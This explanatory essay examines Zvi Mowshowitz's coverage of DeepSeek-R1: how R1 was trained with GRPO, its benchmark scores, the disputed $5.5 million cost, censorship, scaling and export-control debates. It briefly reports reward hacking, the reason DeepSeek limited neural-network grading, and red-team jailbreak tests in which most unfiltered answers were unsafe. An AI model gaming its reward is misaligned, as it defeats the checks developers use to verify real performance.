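# Zvi Mowshowitz's "DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday" and what DeepSeek-R1 showed

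## What was DeepSeek-R1, and how good did Mowshowitz think it was?

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who publishes long, frequent round-ups of AI news on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, and on the forum LessWrong. He believes that AI more capable than humans could well kill everyone, but he is also a keen user of today's models.

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company, an offshoot of a hedge fund, led by its founder Liang Wenfeng. It released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. A reasoning model writes out its working at length, in a text called the chain of thought, before it answers a question. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had introduced this approach some months earlier with a model called o1. OpenAI kept o1's working and weights private, while DeepSeek showed R1's working and published its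 weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, so that anyone with the hardware could run or alter it. On Monday 27 January, a week after R1's release, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17%.

Mowshowitz covered all this in a series of posts. *On DeepSeek's r1* (2025), published on 22 January, goes through DeepSeek's research paper and the first outside tests. "DeepSeek: Panic at the App Store" appeared as the market fell, *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday* (2025) followed two days later, on 29 January, and *DeepSeek: Don't Panic* (2025) came out at the end of the week. The Wednesday post is mostly other people's remarks with Mowshowitz's comments in between, and Mowshowitz assumes readers already know the detailed verdict from 22 January.

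### How DeepSeek trained it

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. The first, R1-Zero, was more an experiment than a product. The team started with V3's base model, which had learned only to predict text, and trained it with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries answers and training shifts it towards those that score well. Laboratories usually show a model worked solutions first, but the DeepSeek team skipped that step because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would narrow what the model tried.

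Every problem had an answer that a program could check. In mathematics, the program compared the final result with the known one, and in coding, it ran the submission against tests. A second reward, weighted equally with the one for correctness, went to answers that put the reasoning and the result between the right tags. The team did not grade the reasoning itself. It also avoided using another neural network as the grader, because models trained at this scale tend to find and exploit a grader's flaws, which is known as reward hacking.

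The rule that turns these rewards into training is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and each answer's reward r becomes an adjusted score A:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one answer in a group of four is right, and we ignore the format reward, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer scores 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes the right answer more probable and the other three less so. To restrain these changes, DeepSeek limited how much credit one update could give for changing an answer's probability, and added a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which the team replaced every 400 steps. DeepSeek used groups of 16, in which a single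 right answer scores 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect on the update. When all the answers are wrong, none scores better than the others, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the question.

An older method, proximal policy optimization, gets its point of comparison from a second network, usually about as large as the model being trained. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves the memory and computation the second network would need.

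Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. In one transcript, the model interrupts its algebra with an "aha moment", which delighted the researchers. Mowshowitz enjoyed it too but asked why anyone was surprised. He argued that ordinary problem-solving strategies were common throughout the training text and that a system rewarded for right answers would learn them.

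R1-Zero was hard to read and drifted between Chinese and English. To make R1, the team started again from the base model in four stages:

1. They collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, used human annotators and V3 to rewrite them as readable first-person reasoning, and fine-tuned the base model on the result.
2. They ran reinforcement learning on checkable problems again, with a bonus for staying in one language. The bonus cost a little performance.
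3. They had the resulting model write many more solutions, kept the good ones, added material on writing and other everyday tasks, and fine-tuned on the whole collection, about 800,000 examples.
4. They ran a last round of reinforcement learning that also covered helpfulness and safety. Here neural networks did some of the marking, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer exposure led to reward hacking.

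Most of this work went into making the model usable. From R1-Zero to R1, the AIME score rose only from 77.9% to 79.8%, while the score on IF-Eval, a test of following formatting instructions, rose from 46.6% to 83.3%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored slightly lower than R1-Zero, at 71.5% compared with 75.8%.

### The scores

Guo and colleagues mainly compare R1 with V3 and the December 2024 version of o1. They took o1's figures from official reports because they had trouble accessing the model from mainland China.

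| Test | What it measures | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces | programming contests (rating) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairing real software | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot | editing code | 49.6% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

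R1 matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming. It trailed o1 in science and code editing, and by a wide margin in factual recall. It was only modestly better than V3 at software work. The team said it had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks because software tests run slowly.

High scores on published tests raise the suspicion that the model had already seen the questions. The team filtered its training data for overlaps with the tests, removing about six million passages in mathematics alone, but concedes that the filter misses paraphrases. AIME 2025 is better evidence that R1's mathematical skill was real, because the test appeared after R1 was trained. R1 solved 75% of it, o1 80% and V3 22%. *Nature* published the work after peer review in September 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

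Outsiders got broadly similar results. On PlanBench, a set of planning puzzles about stacking blocks, Kartik Valmeekam reported that R1 scored 96.6% on the plain version and 39.8% when the wording disguised the task, about level with o1-preview, the earlier release of o1. *DeepSeek: Don't Panic* reports a weaker result on ARC, a test of abstract puzzles, where R1 scored 15.8% against 20.5% for o1 on its low setting. On Chatbot Arena (also called LM Arena), where people vote between two anonymous answers, R1 tied for first with o1 and a Google model in the style-corrected ranking on 24 January. Mowshowitz also tried a game-theory puzzle that another user had seen R1 solve. R1 failed repeatedly when he tried it, repeating the same faulty reasoning after he had pointed out the mistake.

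### The verdict

On 22 January Mowshowitz judged R1's answers "still a notch below o1", with a wider gap to o1 Pro, OpenAI's costlier version. He had no doubt that R1 was by far the best open model. A week later he called it "technically impressive as hell" but added that "the corners DeepSeek cut actually do matter for what people want". He was responding to a digest by the newsletter ChinaTalk, which reported no large-scale move of developers to DeepSeek. According to ChinaTalk, the leading models were better at following coding instructions, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had specific training in using tools. According to DeepSeek's own paper, R1 could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator at all.

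Other informed people thought much the same. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* describes an early consensus that R1 was mostly weaker than o1 but well ahead of everything else on many tasks. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, was more generous and congratulated DeepSeek on "an o1-level reasoning model". Each description fits some rows of the table, but "a notch below" seems the better summary for a general user, who asks for facts and working code more often than for competition answers.

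Mowshowitz most valued R1's visible reasoning. "Read the chain of thought. Leave the output", he wrote. He could see where R1 had misread a question, fix the prompt, or pick out a single thought to develop. (When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credited DeepSeek with showing the chain of thought first, Mowshowitz pointed out that Google's Gemini Flash Thinking had done so weeks earlier.) He also found the reasoning "very human" and was "remarkably comfortable with it". That impression should be discounted, because the human manner was a product decision. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek's annotators recast the reasoning in the first person because users find that more engaging, and Guo and colleagues warn that the style may "elicit unwarranted trust". The visible reasoning is still useful for debugging a prompt.

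### Why the training had begun to work

Rewarding a model for right answers is an obvious idea, and researchers had tried it for years with poor results. The Wednesday post quotes a dispute over what had changed. A commentator called Thebes proposed that V3 had been trained on the chains of thought people had posted online over the previous couple of years, which gave GRPO a starting point. A researcher named Prithviraj answered "Simply, no". He had run the same kind of training on models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Qwen Math in 2024, and thought the reinforcement learning had stayed constant while the base models improved. Mowshowitz calls this "the first obvious thought". Janus, who explores language models' behaviour under a pseudonym, found Thebes's idea interesting, and remarked that R1 understood unusually clearly what language models are.

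The starting point matters on either account, because a model that never succeeds gets no useful signal from GRPO. V3's base model was already solving about one AIME problem in six when training began.

DeepSeek's description of its data gives Thebes some support. The team says V3's base model had seen many reasoning traces in mathematical and coding text, which let it produce plausible candidate solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some web pages in the data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. But the data stopped in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1-preview, so those answers cannot have been copies of o1's reasoning.

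The same paper contains a rough natural experiment that gives Prithviraj's explanation some support. The team applied nearly the same reinforcement learning to a smaller base model, Qwen2.5-32B from the Chinese company Alibaba. It reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, while R1-Zero, which started from a stronger base model, had reached 77.9%. But the two base models differ in size and training data, so the result doesn't distinguish his explanation from Thebes's. The explanations may not even conflict, since a supply of worked reasoning is one of the things that makes a base model better. Separating them would take two base models of equal size, one of them trained with the worked reasoning filtered out.

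It is unclear whether the training creates ability or only makes existing ability more reliable. Guo and colleagues lean towards the second reading when they write that base models "inherently possess substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks". Sampling an ordinary model many times and taking a vote does not achieve the same result. With 64 attempts per problem, OpenAI's GPT-4o improved only from 9.3% to 13.4% on AIME 2024. However, GPT-4o is not R1's base model, and a vote can miss a right answer that appears only once or twice. A better test would count how many problems V3's base model solves at least once in a large number of tries, but the comparison with R1 does not include this.

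### Turning other models into reasoners

DeepSeek also published six smaller models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on the 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. The distilled Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while a model of the same size trained directly with reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. For small models, distillation from a strong reasoning model works better than direct reinforcement learning. Even the smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9%, three times GPT-4o's score. On graduate-level science questions, this model scored well below GPT-4o. It beat GPT-4o on one of the two programming tests (Codeforces) and scored lower on the other (LiveCodeBench).

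Mowshowitz summarises this as a finding that "it only takes ~800k samples" of good reasoning to convert another model. That is a little loose, because the samples also included ordinary writing tasks, and DeepSeek did not test whether fewer than 800,000 would be enough. He adds that the true number may be far lower, citing Alex Dimakis, who had beaten o1-preview with 17,000 examples. *DeepSeek: Don't Panic* also describes Sky-T1, which a group at Berkeley made from 17,000 examples for $450. Mowshowitz doubted that its benchmark scores would carry over to real use, but accepted that a halfway decent reasoner was now "dirt cheap" to make.

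From this he concludes that whoever publishes a base model's weights has in effect published its reasoning version too, whether or not anyone has built it yet. He calls this "v3 Implies r1". Turning a base model into a reasoning model costs little. DeepSeek later priced the computing for R1's conversion at $294,000, and Amodei agreed that making R1 once V3 existed "was probably very cheap". The method is public, and anyone can use R1 to generate training examples indefinitely. Nobody can recall published weights, and in his view stripping out a model's safety training is trivial. A developer deciding whether a base model is safe to release should therefore consider what its reasoning version could do.

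The argument is sound for tasks whose answers can be checked. Nearly all the evidence that a base model can be cheaply converted into a reasoning model comes from mathematics, coding and science questions, and Guo and colleagues say they had no reliable reward for tasks such as writing. The base model also limits the result, as the gap between the distilled models and R1 shows. Neither limitation does much to reassure anyone worried about a capable open model that writes code.

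### Censorship in the weights and on the website

The Wednesday post is more confident than the evidence allowed about one factual claim, that only DeepSeek's website censors R1's answers. Mowshowitz writes that if you run R1 on your own hardware and ask it a question that the Chinese Communist Party dislikes, it "will give you a good, well-balanced answer".

He is right about the website. Users had watched R1 begin to answer questions about Tiananmen Square or the Dalai Lama and then seen the text vanish. DeepSeek's paper describes a filter that would do this. The service checks each query against a list of keywords, then uses V3 to review any match under a set of rules and determine whether to retract the exchange. One rule requires compliance with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". The downloaded weights don't include this filter. When the team attacked R1 with prompts designed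 to defeat its safety training, 85.9% of its answers were unsafe without the filter and 4.3% with it. Those tests covered harmful content in general, not specifically politics.

Mowshowitz's post of 22 January was more careful than his post of the following Wednesday about whether the weights are free of political censorship. The earlier post cites Kevin Xu, who had found the locally run model uncensored, and a locally hosted R1 that discussed the events of 1989 reasonably. It also quotes David Finsterwalder, who got "tons of refusals" from the 7-, 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions, and in it Mowshowitz concedes that there was "clearly some amount of bias in the model layer". The later post omits that qualification.

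Finsterwalder tested distilled models rather than R1 itself. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions are Meta's Llama, retrained on examples from DeepSeek's own reasoning model. Those examples are the most likely source of the refusals, since Meta had no obvious reason to teach Llama to avoid subjects sensitive to Beijing. R1 itself could also have learned to refuse in the last stage of its training, which rewarded answers that met DeepSeek's safety guidelines. A self-hosted R1 evidently said a good deal that the website would have deleted, but these reports do not support the claim that it answered freely on every subject.

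## What did the $5.5 million pay for?

The $5.5 million figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which covers only V3. DeepSeek multiplied the total hours its chips spent training V3 by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower connections between chips to comply with US export rules.

| Stage of V3's training | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
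|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text | 2,664,000 | $5.328M |
| Learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238M |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010M |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576M |

Nearly all the money went on the first stage. V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and each trillion took 180,000 chip-hours. On 2,048 chips, the whole stage comes to about 54 days. In the same passage, DeepSeek says that the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a model to see what it contributes.

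The number of hours is believable. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, by a research group that tracks AI's costs and inputs, checks it from V3's design. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that only some of its parameters, 37 billion out of 671 billion, work on any one token. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to correct the model afterwards:

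6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

An H800 can perform about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision DeepSeek used. Over 2.664 million hours, the chips therefore used about 23% of their capacity for useful arithmetic. That rate is unremarkable, and Epoch AI considers the reported hours "if anything high". *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) separately estimates about 2.5 million hours using standard formulas. It puts their cost at only $2.9 million because it assumes cheaper chip time, so the dollar figure is less certain than the hours.

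Both checks take the number of tokens from DeepSeek. Outsiders can verify a model's size but not how much text it was trained on, as Amodei notes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. The calculations therefore show only that DeepSeek's account is consistent.

### What the figure leaves out

Mowshowitz opens the Wednesday post by asking readers to calm down about the $5.5 million figure. He accepts it as the market price of the computing that directly trained V3, and he agrees that DeepSeek worked very cheaply compared with its competitors, but he objects to people treating it as the full cost of creating R1. He doesn't go as far as the entrepreneur Palmer Luckey, who called the figure "bogus", and he rejects the idea that it was a Chinese psychological operation. He thinks the people discussing it had mostly misled themselves.

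Bank of America went further, calling DeepSeek's claim "misleading" because it left out the cost of research, experiments and data, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. DeepSeek had disclosed those exclusions itself, so the criticism applies more to the headlines than to the technical report.

One of Mowshowitz's objections is that DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster instead of renting chips. It had tuned that cluster closely to its software, and building it cost far more than $5.5 million. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open language models at the research institute Ai2, gives a market price of $30,000 for an H100. At that price, 2,048 chips would cost $61 million.

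But DeepSeek still had the chips after it trained V3. If they last four years, a 54-day run uses up about $2.3 million of their purchase price. Electricity, buildings and networking add to that, so a charge of $2 an hour doesn't look unreasonable. The full purchase price matters more to anyone hoping to repeat the run, who would need that money at the start and might not get the same efficiency from an ordinary rented cluster.

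The $5.5 million figure also excludes the cost of training R1 from V3. In his post of 22 January, Mowshowitz passed on an estimate from Anthropic's Claude of $2–3 million for that step and called it reasonable. DeepSeek first disclosed the cost in September 2025, in material accompanying the *Nature* version of its paper. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model, which means Claude's estimate was about seven to ten times too high.

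The details in *DeepSeek-R1* reproduce that sum. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for 198 hours to train R1-Zero and for another 80 hours to train R1, and spent 5,000 chip-hours producing the fine-tuning data:

(512 × 198 + 512 × 80 + 5,000) × $2 = $294,672

The sum covers only the successful runs, not salaries, preparatory trials on older A100 chips, or two approaches to reasoning that DeepSeek tried and abandoned. Before the disclosure, Epoch AI had estimated about $1 million, assuming that R1-Zero wrote 64 answers to each question during training rather than the actual 16.

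The low cost surprised other specialists too. In *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) suspected that DeepSeek had not disclosed R1's computing because doing so would show it had more chips than it claimed. DeepSeek later reported using a cluster a quarter the size of V3's. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), another Chinese company, MiniMax, put the reinforcement learning for its M1 model at $530,000, a similar cost that makes DeepSeek's easier to believe.

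Correcting Claude's mistake weakens Mowshowitz's point about the omission of R1's training, since including it raises the $5.576 million by only about 5%. The correction also strengthens his argument that anyone with a good base model can cheaply make a reasoning model.

The omission of staff, data and earlier experiments matters much more. Lambert estimates that the experiments behind V3's main training run used two to four times as much computing as DeepSeek reported for the model, or $11–22 million at the same hourly rate. He bases this on normal practice, in which a laboratory tests ideas on many small models before a large run. His own team fine-tuned about 1,000 models to settle the recipe for Tülu 3, and only one of them would count towards the published training cost. Lambert points out that the reported figure also excludes work on the early R1-series model from which V3 learned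 some of its reasoning. The V3 report lists 139 technical authors, whose pay he thinks could easily exceed $10 million a year.

### DeepSeek's total spending

DeepSeek has not published accounts that show its total spending, and outside estimates differ in what they count. Lambert puts a year of operations at around $500 million, though he admits he knows little about business costs in China. Patel and colleagues are "confident" that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history. They also estimate about $1.6 billion for servers and another $944 million to operate them.

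The larger estimate is less certain because it depends on a belief that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the H800 and the weaker H20. Patel and colleagues attribute about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s to DeepSeek, and say it had ordered many more H20s. They add that DeepSeek shared its chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, which also used them for trading, so some of the $1.6 billion paid for something other than language models.

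Amodei's figure of about $1 billion for the chips is not independent evidence, because he took the count of 50,000 from the same firm. He warned that the count might be wrong. He had earlier told interviewers that all 50,000 chips were H100s, but he corrected this in the essay.

The spending seems safely in the hundreds of millions of dollars. If Lambert's annual figure is about right, V3's final run accounted for roughly 1% of a year's spending.

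Whether DeepSeek was poor by American standards depends on which company it is compared with. Amodei concludes that its total spending was "not vastly different" from that of US AI laboratories, while Lambert contrasts it with technology companies whose AI budgets were approaching or passing $10 billion a year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, which is close to Lambert's estimate for DeepSeek. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion.

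### Was V3 unusually cheap?

Amodei accepts the $6 million figure for the sake of argument and says it was roughly what anyone should have expected. He compares it with the cost of training a single American model, since the billions that US companies spend also pay for research and much else. He writes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic trained nine to twelve months before his essay, cost "a few $10M's to train".

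He argues that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should have cost three to four times less by the time of V3. V3 was also worse than Sonnet, by an amount he equates with a twofold difference in training cost. Multiplying the fourfold saving by two gives an eightfold saving, which he says would be "totally normal".

Both numbers are Amodei's judgements. He introduces the fourfold rate as a guess, and in an interview with ChinaTalk he called it "roughly that, give or take". His team's published estimate from 2020 was 1.68-fold a year, but that covered only better algorithms, and he believes progress has since sped up. He calls the twofold allowance for quality generous to V3 but doesn't show how he arrived at it. He also runs a competitor of DeepSeek and withholds Sonnet's exact cost.

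The conclusion depends on these choices. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper, which on Amodei's assumptions is no better than the trend. But if the gap was only nine months and the two models were equally good, the trend predicts a 2.8-fold saving (4^0.75), and V3's saving was almost twice that. The disagreement is therefore largely about V3's quality. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as Sonnet overall and slightly worse on software engineering. Amodei considered Sonnet much better at real-world coding, and Lambert, after a week of daily use, found V3 very capable but less enjoyable than Claude.

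DeepSeek looks more exceptional when compared with models whose training costs are public. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100 hours, 11 times V3's total, for comparable or worse results. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B only five months before V3, and a fourfold annual decline in costs would explain less than a twofold saving in that time.

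The savings came from solving some hard engineering problems. V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 specialised subnetworks, or experts, most of which sit on different chips. Epoch AI calculates that, over ordinary links, sending tokens to their experts could take more than 11 days of a 55-day run, and all traffic in both directions could take longer than the run itself. DeepSeek had chips exchange data while they calculated, and steered tokens towards groups of experts on nearby chips. It also compressed the key-value cache, the data a model keeps about earlier text. Amodei praises the work on this cache in particular and calls V3 "the real innovation", more interesting than R1.

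American companies may have had equally good methods that they kept private. Patel and colleagues say the leading US laboratories had already been training at the low numerical precision that DeepSeek used. Epoch AI's best guess was that DeepSeek trailed them by about six months in software efficiency. OpenAI later trained its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2.1 million H100 hours, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM*. V3's engineering was outstanding among open models, but the evidence doesn't show that DeepSeek had overtaken the best private laboratories.

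### The price of using R1

Customers pay by the token, and that price need not follow the cost of training. DeepSeek charged about $0.55 per million input tokens for R1 and $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1. R1 was about 27 times cheaper, which Mowshowitz rounds up to 30.

He then reduces the price advantage to about tenfold for anyone who wants only the final answer, because DeepSeek charged for R1's reasoning tokens. These made up 60–80% of its output, by R1's own estimate. The adjustment makes sense only if OpenAI did not charge for o1's hidden reasoning. If OpenAI charged for it at the output rate, customers of both companies paid for reasoning, and the price gap remained about 27-fold for outputs of the same length.

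The cost of running the PlanBench puzzles suggests that OpenAI did charge for hidden reasoning. If hidden reasoning had been free, and both models had written similar amounts, R1 would have been only 5 to 11 times cheaper than o1-preview. Valmeekam found that it was 21 times cheaper. The models may have reasoned at different lengths, and o1-preview was not the final o1, but Mowshowitz's tenfold figure was probably too low.

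The PlanBench costs also show why token prices can mislead. Claude Sonnet was much more expensive per token than R1, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, but running the test on Sonnet cost about a fifth as much because it wrote far less. Sonnet also did badly on the puzzles.

R1's low price is weak evidence that it was equally cheap to run. Epoch AI attributes most of the price gap between R1 and o1 to OpenAI's large profit margin and DeepSeek's very small one. Patel and colleagues think DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers, though they also credit its compressed cache, which needs about 93% less memory than the standard kind. They note that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was cheaper than R1.

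Prices have kept falling, at rates that depend heavily on the measure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that token prices at a fixed level of performance fall 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year. It also cites a study in which the cost of getting a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only about 3-fold on AIME 2024. In "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology" (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a 27-fold price cut represents about fifteen months of progress. DeepSeek offered that cut within weeks of the full o1's release, partly by accepting a much smaller margin.

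## Did R1 show that computing power matters less, or that China had caught up?

R1's low cost led many people to conclude that AI companies no longer needed so many chips. The journalist Karen Hao made the point broadly in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, writing that DeepSeek had demonstrated that relentless scaling is "not the only, and far from the best, way to develop AI". She also seems to have written that the case for scaling "has always been more of an argument based in business than in science", a line the post attributes to another commentator.

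Mowshowitz disagrees that R1 showed computing power matters less. He thinks DeepSeek learned to get more out of each chip, and that the same methods with more chips would have produced a better model. Most of the people he quotes agree. Yoav Goldberg, a language processing researcher, pointed out that V3 was one of the largest models by number of parameters and was trained on a huge amount of text. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that better algorithms improve the performance a model gets from a given amount of compute, while scaling improves performance by adding compute.

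A simple formula shows why efficiency doesn't replace scale. If a company has an amount of compute C, and its methods get e times as much out of each unit as some older baseline, then

effective compute = e × C

Suppose DeepSeek has 1 unit of compute, an American rival has 10, and DeepSeek's new methods make each unit as effective as 3. DeepSeek then has 3 units of effective compute, but once the rival copies the published methods, it has 30, so its lead is still tenfold. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in effective compute cuts a model's avoidable error by about the same fraction, however much compute it started with. A company that becomes more efficient therefore still benefits from buying more chips.

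This assumes that the new methods still work at a larger scale. DeepSeek's results are encouraging, since nearly the same reinforcement learning achieved much more with V3 than with a far smaller base model. Brown and two of the others who defend scaling in the post worked for OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in the answer, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting them. It also doesn't refute all of Hao's claim. More compute can keep improving models and still not be the best use of the money, which depends on how much the improvement is worth.

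### Several ways to scale

Mark Chen of OpenAI explained R1's low cost by saying that developers could now improve a model in two ways. They can use pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, and reasoning. They can reach a given level of ability with the cheapest mix of the two, or spend more on both, as OpenAI intended to do.

Mowshowitz counts at least four axes: how many tokens a model reasons with, how well it applies its intelligence to reasoning, how much intelligence it has, and how much of all this it delivers per dollar or unit of compute. He adds that models can extend to new uses and to media other than text. The list is informal, and its fourth item is the e in the formula above, which multiplies the others. He also doubts Chen's claim that serving a model cheaply has little to do with making it better. If a model gives better answers when it reasons for longer,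 cheaper reasoning allows better answers for the same money.

DeepSeek got so close partly because this axis was new. In January 2025 nobody had spent much on reinforcement learning for reasoning, so a company with few chips could nearly match the leader. Amodei called this a "crossover point" and expected it to pass as companies spent more. Aiden McLaughlin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compared it to racing cars that look level as they brake for a sharp turn, until the ones with the biggest engines pull away.

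### Rules based on training compute

Some AI rules apply only to models whose training took more than a set amount of computation. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. President Biden's executive order of 2023, which President Trump rescinded, required companies to report on models above 10²⁶. Mowshowitz argues that DeepSeek had not made such thresholds pointless, because other laboratories were still getting better results with more compute.

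R1 nevertheless fell below both thresholds, although it matched o1 in mathematics. Training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's figure, and turning it into R1 added little. If the compute needed for a given ability falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, an ability that first appears at 10²⁵ operations needs 2.5 × 10²⁴ a year later and about 6 × 10²³ the year after. Distillation can further reduce the compute needed for the final steps. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but the rules would then cover more and more small developers.

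A government can still use a threshold to identify the companies likely to reach a new ability first, and to get some time to study that ability before cheaper versions appear. Mowshowitz's answer is right for that purpose. But a threshold cannot stop those below it from acquiring a dangerous ability, and published weights shorten the time available to study it.

### Pioneers and followers

A follower knows that its goal is reachable, can skip many of the leader's failed experiments, and can study the leader's products. The ChinaTalk digest in the Wednesday post claims that "Chasers Require 1/10th the Compute". Mowshowitz calls this important "at least directionally". Because the passage he quotes gives no calculation, it can support only the direction of the claim.

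If the estimate is roughly right, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute could match each advance a few months later and still be unable to make the next one itself. So being close behind would be poor evidence that it was about to overtake the leader.

Mowshowitz considers DeepSeek a follower, though "far more of an innovator than other Chinese AI companies". He says its original contribution was in compute efficiency, "which is what chasers do best". It also saved effort by working only on text, which he thinks it had to do because it was short of compute. He concludes that the American lead was smaller than people had thought but that the United States was "very much still in the dominant position".

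### Was DeepSeek short of chips?

Mowshowitz reports that Liang said in November 2024 that export controls and a lack of chips were what limited DeepSeek, and that DeepSeek used its sudden prestige to ask for support for computing infrastructure in China. Liang had some reason to stress the shortage, since he was seeking that support, but later events back up his claim. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) quotes the announcement of DeepSeek's next major model, in which the company attributes its limited service to "constraints on high-end compute" and says it expects to cut prices sharply once Huawei ships more chips. The same article cites a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr that DeepSeek had postponed work on generating images and other media because it lacked computing power and cash.

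Opponents of export controls argue that the controls forced Chinese companies to become efficient and to build an alternative to Nvidia. V4 gives this view some support. DeepSeek adapted it to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, using a compact number format that several makers' chips can handle and writing much of the low-level code in a language that isn't specific to Nvidia. In December 2026, DeepSeek published the code that runs its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips for large numbers of users. Cui (2026), in *Science and Technology Daily*, reports a median wait of 277 milliseconds for the first output, with inputs averaging 98,400 tokens. The system had already processed and stored 97.2% of that input, which makes this speed much easier to reach. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher Cui interviewed, argues that running models for everyday use on Chinese chips could free the best foreign chips for training.

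DeepSeek still depends on American chips for training. ChinaTalk concludes that it trained V4 on Nvidia hardware. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire writes that US officials believe these were smuggled Blackwell chips, which the US bans from sale to China. He notes that DeepSeek's V4 paper doesn't name its training chips. Huawei planned to ship 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, which ChinaTalk equates to one week of American chip production after adjusting for quality.

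Export controls could hold a company back now and still strengthen its domestic suppliers over a decade, so the two views are partly about different periods. DeepSeek's success cannot show which view is right, because nobody can observe what the same team would have done with unlimited chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so R1 did not test the stricter rules that followed. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes "a rotating cast of dozens" of strong Chinese developers. Because DeepSeek is famous for having succeeded, a fair test would compare all of these developers, including those that failed, with similar companies that could buy any chips they wanted.

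### DeepSeek after R1

DeepSeek released an updated R1, called R1-0528, in May 2025. In *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment* (2025), Mowshowitz judged it a solid upgrade but "definitely not at the frontier". He quotes tests by Epoch AI:

| Test | Original R1 | R1-0528 | A leading rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 72% | 76% | 84% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 53% | 66% | 84% (o3) |

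On SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, R1-0528 scored 33%, well short of Claude 4. Peter Wildeford estimated from such results that DeepSeek was about five months behind in science and eleven months behind in software.

Mowshowitz also treated the lack of public excitement as evidence, reasoning that people would have noticed a cheap, open model at the frontier. This is weaker evidence than the test scores, because he argues in the same post that public excitement had exaggerated the original R1. More usefully, he said in advance that an unimpressive successor to R1, or a long wait for one, would suggest that the January panic had been an overreaction and that the compute shortage was a serious obstacle. V3.1 followed in August 2025, and he titled his post about it "DeepSeek v3.1 Is Not Having a Moment".

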